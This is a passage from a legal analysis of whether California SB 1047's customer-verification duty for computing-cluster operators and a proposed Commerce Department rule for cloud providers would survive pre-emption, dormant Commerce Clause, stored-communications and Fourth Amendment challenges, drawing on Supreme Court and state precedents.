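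That argument looks weak, because Pennsylvania's law singled out foreigners and section 22604 did not. Federal regulation of rented computing power was also far from pervasive. The Commerce rule would have required almost nothing of American customers, who would have made up most of those covered by section 22604.

Conflict pre-emption is a closer question. Providers could have complied with both rules, so a challenger would have had to show that section 22604 obstructed federal policy. The strongest argument would have relied on Commerce's exemption for providers with an approved abuse-deterrence programme, because California would still have required those providers to identify their largest customers.

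Two car safety cases show how a court might have analysed this. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices, and the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit that would in effect have required airbags. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), it allowed a similar lawsuit over seat belts because preserving the carmaker's choice was not a significant aim of the regulation. Commerce's exemption looks more like the choice in *Williamson*. The department offered it to reduce the burden on providers, and an exempt provider would still have had to name foreign customers in its training reports.

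### The Burma case

*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) is the closest precedent on state laws that affect foreign policy. In June 1996, Massachusetts barred its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma, with a few exceptions. Three months later, Congress imposed its own sanctions on Burma and let the president tighten or suspend them. A trade group sued over the Massachusetts law. In 1998, 34 of its members were on the state's list of restricted companies.

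The Supreme Court held that federal law pre-empted the Massachusetts law. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice David Souter gave three reasons. The state's permanent boycott left the president with less to offer Burma in return for reform. The law penalised companies and conduct that Congress had deliberately left alone. It also weakened the president's ability to negotiate for the whole country, and foreign governments had formally protested. Massachusetts argued that both laws had the same goal and that some companies could comply with both. Souter answered that the laws' methods still conflicted, even if their goal was the same.

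His answer rules out the simplest defence of section 22604, which is that both governments wanted to stop the misuse of AI and a provider could satisfy both. The second reason also has a parallel in the cloud rules. Massachusetts had penalised foreign companies that the federal sanctions left out, much as California would have made providers question American customers whom the Commerce proposal did not cover.

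But the two omissions had different causes. Congress had chosen how much pressure to put on Burma and on whom. Commerce left out American customers because the presidential orders and the emergency law concerned foreigners. That doesn't suggest anyone in Washington wanted to protect Americans from such questions. Section 22604 also imposed no boycott. A French laboratory could still have rented a cluster after stating its purpose, so the president would have lost no bargaining power over France.

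The case for pre-emption would have been stronger if California had used the records to block foreign customers. For example, if its Attorney General had obtained an injunction against renting to a particular Chinese company while the president was negotiating with Beijing over access to chips, the state's action would have been much more like the Massachusetts boycott. But section 22604 gave the Attorney General no clear power to seek such an order against an operator that had done its checks.

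### A state law that only asked for information

Three years later, in *American Ins. Assn. v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that only required disclosure and imposed no boycott. The law required any insurer doing business in California to disclose information about all policies that it or a related company had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. According to Saunders's *An Iron Fist or Kid Gloves* (2004), the legislature wanted to help Holocaust victims and their heirs settle claims.

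The president had made agreements with Germany, Austria and France that relied on voluntary funds and voluntary disclosure, as ThinkAdvisor's *Supreme Court Rejects Calif. Holocaust Disclosure Law* (2003) explains. California threatened to revoke the licences of insurers that refused to disclose. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this interfered with the president's diplomacy.

*Garamendi* shows that a duty to hand over business records can intrude on foreign affairs. The insurance law in that case applied to American and foreign insurers alike, but it concerned events in Europe that the president was already negotiating about. Ignoring nationality would therefore have given California only limited protection. Section 22604 was in a stronger position because its subject was also neutral, since it applied to a quantity of computing power, wherever the customer came from.

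Breedon (2007), in *Garamendi's Unspoken Assumptions*, argues that lower courts risk applying *Garamendi* too broadly. She reads the Court as having assumed a formal source of federal law, a connection to a foreign entity, and a sign that the executive meant to override the state law. A final Commerce rule might have supplied the formal source, and a French customer the foreign connection. A sign of intent to override state law would have been hard to find, given what Commerce wrote about federalism. This is one scholar's reading, but the Supreme Court has also read the case narrowly. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it described *Garamendi* and similar decisions as concerning agreements to settle claims against foreign governments or nationals.

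The federal appeals court that covers California has been stricter. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), it struck down a state law that gave victims of the Armenian genocide more time to sue insurers, even though it found no conflict with a specific federal policy. The law appeared to be about insurance, but the judges concluded that its real purpose was to express a view on a foreign policy question.

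A challenger could have used that approach against section 22604 by quoting Wiener, who had explained the customer checks partly as a defence against "geopolitical adversaries". The bill's text and findings would have been a good answer, because they concerned public safety, a traditional state responsibility, and the section did not require operators to ask where a customer came from.

Later federal action against state AI laws could change this analysis, but an executive order cannot override a state statute by itself. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, where it would have to persuade a judge with arguments about pre-emption or interstate commerce. Congress could settle the matter by passing a law, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Even a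 moratorium might not cover a duty on companies that rent out hardware, depending on how Congress defined AI regulation.

### Clusters outside California

Section 22604 had no stated geographic limit, so a court would first have had to decide how far the legislature meant it to apply. California courts presume that a state statute does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011). The section would have covered a cluster in San Jose, but almost certainly not one in Texas that a Texan company rented to a customer in Ohio.

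The difficult cases fall in between, with only part of the transaction taking place in California. A cloud company based in California might approve customers at its headquarters but keep the chips in Iowa, or a laboratory in San Francisco might rent a cluster in Oregon. The bill's aims support covering such cases, since a model trained in Iowa could be used to attack a Californian power grid. But the legislature could easily have covered them expressly in section 22604 and did not.

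If the section did cover such clusters, it would also have had to comply with the dormant Commerce Clause. This US constitutional doctrine lets courts strike down state laws that discriminate against other states' businesses or unduly burden interstate trade, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Section 22604 did not discriminate, because it imposed the same duties on operators from every state.

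The leading case is now the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It concerned California's Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel conditions, even if farmers in other states raised them. Producers argued that a state may almost never enforce a law that in practice controls business elsewhere. NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023) reports that all nine justices rejected such a rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) concluded that the decision narrows the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine for laws that do not discriminate against out-of-state business.

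*Ross* would have helped California defend a duty that led companies to change their practices nationwide. A cloud company that uses the same order form everywhere because California requires it is much like an Iowa farmer who builds bigger pens to comply with Proposition 12. But Proposition 12 regulated sales inside California, and the Court distinguished it from laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions between people with no connection to the state. *Ross* therefore does not protect a rule for the Texan company and its Ohio customer.

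The company with headquarters in California and chips in Iowa is harder to classify. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the federal appeals court struck down part of a California law that made sellers pay artists a share when their work was resold. The court held that California could not apply the law to a sale in another state just because the seller lived in California. A cloud company could have relied on that decision. California could have replied that *Ross* has since weakened it, and that the company's staff would do the checking at its California headquarters.

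A challenger could also have invoked the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law fails if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The justices in *Ross* disagreed about this test and produced no majority opinion on how it applied to Proposition 12. But by the Chief Justice's count, most of them retained the test, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant*.

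Section 22604 would probably have passed this test. Asking a few customers about their plans costs little, and even a shutdown system is a small expense compared with a contract worth $100 million or more. The benefits were uncertain, but judges are reluctant to overrule a legislature's view of a safety risk. Renting to a French laboratory is foreign trade, however, and in foreign trade cases courts also ask whether a state has kept the country from speaking with one voice. In *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), the Court upheld California's method of taxing multinational companies despite foreign protests, because Congress had known of such methods and not stopped them.

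### Handing over customer records

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, is a more serious obstacle for both texts. It covers companies that offer storage or processing to the public over a network, including most IaaS providers. They may not give a government body records about a customer unless an exception applies. Officials can use a subpoena to obtain basic details such as name, address, connection times, network address and means of payment. They normally need a warrant, a court order or the customer's consent to obtain other customer records. To get the court order, they must show specific facts suggesting that the records matter to a criminal investigation.

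The list of basic details closely matches what Trump's 2021 order called for providers to collect, including the phrase "means and source of payment". The match may be deliberate, and it meant that providers would have had to keep the details investigators could already demand by subpoena.

California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act, in force since 2016, also limits state officials. They generally need a warrant to make a company produce information about electronic communications, including IP addresses. They can use a subpoena if they are not investigating a crime and no other law forbids it. These limits do not cover basic subscriber details, such as names and contact information, and the Act does not bind federal agencies.

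| Record | Federal privacy law | California's limits on its own officials |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and telephone | Subpoena | Not covered |
| Means and source of payment | Subpoena | Unclear |
| IP addresses and access times | Subpoena | Warrant, or a subpoena in a civil investigation |
| Business purpose and training plans | Warrant, court order or consent | Unclear |

SB 1047 required operators to give the Attorney General records "upon request", without a subpoena. Where the bill conflicted with the federal act, the act would have prevailed, and section 22609 allowed for that. The Attorney General would have lost little access to names and payment details, because California law already lets the office issue subpoenas in an investigation. The most useful records, the customer's business purpose and the operator's assessment of the customer's intent, would have been harder to obtain.

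The operator could also have read narrowly the bill's requirement to provide "appropriate records of actions taken" under the section. Those records might mean only its policies and a note that it had done each check, without the raw IP logs. That reading would have avoided most of the conflict with both privacy laws, but it would have left the Attorney General with little to investigate.

The identity checks in Commerce's proposal fit the federal act better than its reporting requirements do. Providers would have kept the identity records themselves, and one stated purpose of the proposal was to "facilitate law enforcement requests" for them. Investigators could have kept using subpoenas to get the records. It is less clear whether the yearly certification fit the act, because it would have had to list every foreign reseller, and each reseller is itself a customer.

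The training report conflicts with the act most directly, because the provider would have sent Commerce a foreign customer's details without a subpoena or a criminal investigation. The trade associations and BSA raised this problem in their comments. Commerce could reasonably have replied that the emergency-powers law lets the president require reports on the transactions it covers. But Congress passed the privacy act nine years later and wrote it specifically for customer records, so a court might have given it priority.

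Consent would probably have been the easiest solution. A provider could have required every large foreign customer to agree to the reports in its contract. Customers might have called this consent forced, but a company negotiating a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars can read the terms and go elsewhere. A provider could also have argued that the act did not apply because a cluster built for one customer is not a service offered "to the public".

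### Inspection without a judge

The constitutional objection to "upon request" comes from *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle and means of payment, keep the records for 90 days, and show them to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the inspection provision violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, because a business must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before it faces a penalty for refusing. The Court did not question the duty to keep the records.

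The decision supports SB 1047's duty to collect information but casts doubt on its duty to hand that information over. An operator would have had more protection than a Los Angeles hotel, because the Attorney General could have penalized it only by suing. Still, to get a judge's review, the operator would have had to refuse the request and risk a $50,000 penalty if the judge disagreed. A court could have saved the provision by reading "request" to mean a subpoena, which the operator could have challenged before complying.

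Commerce would have required a provider to produce its written customer identification programme within ten days. That demand is less intrusive, since the programme describes procedures and need not name customers, and ten days is long enough to go to court. But the proposal did not provide for review by a neutral official, since the Secretary of Commerce would have decided any dispute over a penalty.

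Training reports raise a different question because providers would have had to file them without an official's request. In 2018, New York City passed a law requiring home-rental platforms such as Airbnb to file monthly reports on their hosts. A federal judge blocked the law in January 2019, finding that it probably violated the Fourth Amendment. The city wanted records on thousands of hosts whether or not it suspected them of anything. Commerce could have argued that its proposal was different because it would receive only a few reports a year, each about a model it considered a possible security threat.

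### Privacy objections and the bank cases

In a March 2024 letter, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024), or EFF, took the formal position "support if amended" on SB 1047, but it wanted the bill cut back to only the public computing cluster. It objected that the bill was unclear about how state officials and police could demand customers' information or a model's shutdown. EFF said this could lead to government control over models that people were using lawfully.

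The August amendments partly addressed this by leaving the Attorney General as the only recipient of the records and allowing company contacts, but they did not settle who could order a shutdown. Most of the customers were also large companies, so the section threatened personal privacy much less than the federal checks on small accounts did.

Commerce had asked in 2021 how its rule would fit with European and Californian data protection law. Some commenters wanted police to have easier access to the records of domain name companies, while others feared that the rule would disrupt talks on international data flows. The department replied in its proposal that the information was either not protected by those laws or covered by an exemption, but it didn't name the exemption, and its reply was too brief to reassure a European customer. Under EU law, a legal duty justifies the use of personal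 data only if the EU or a member state imposes it, so a provider would have needed another justification to collect a French founder's details.

The best defence of both texts comes from banking law. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's record-keeping rules and the duty to report large cash transactions. Two justices in the majority warned that much broader reporting could invade privacy. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that customers have no Fourth Amendment interest in the records a bank keeps about them. If a cloud company is like a bank, its customers could not have used the Fourth Amendment to keep their payment details from investigators.

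The Court limited that reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required a warrant for a week of a mobile phone's location records even though the phone company held them. A lawyer could argue that years of IP logs also reveal where people have been. This argument is weak for a laboratory's engineers logging in from an office, but stronger for an individual who routes all her internet traffic through a rented server.

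California's constitution gives customers more protection from state officials. In *Burrows v. Superior Court* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that a customer could reasonably expect privacy in his bank statements, which police had obtained by asking his banks, without legal process. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General obtain customer records in nearly the same way. Replacing "upon request" with "in response to a subpoena" would have met this objection and the one based on *Patel* without changing the records operators kept.
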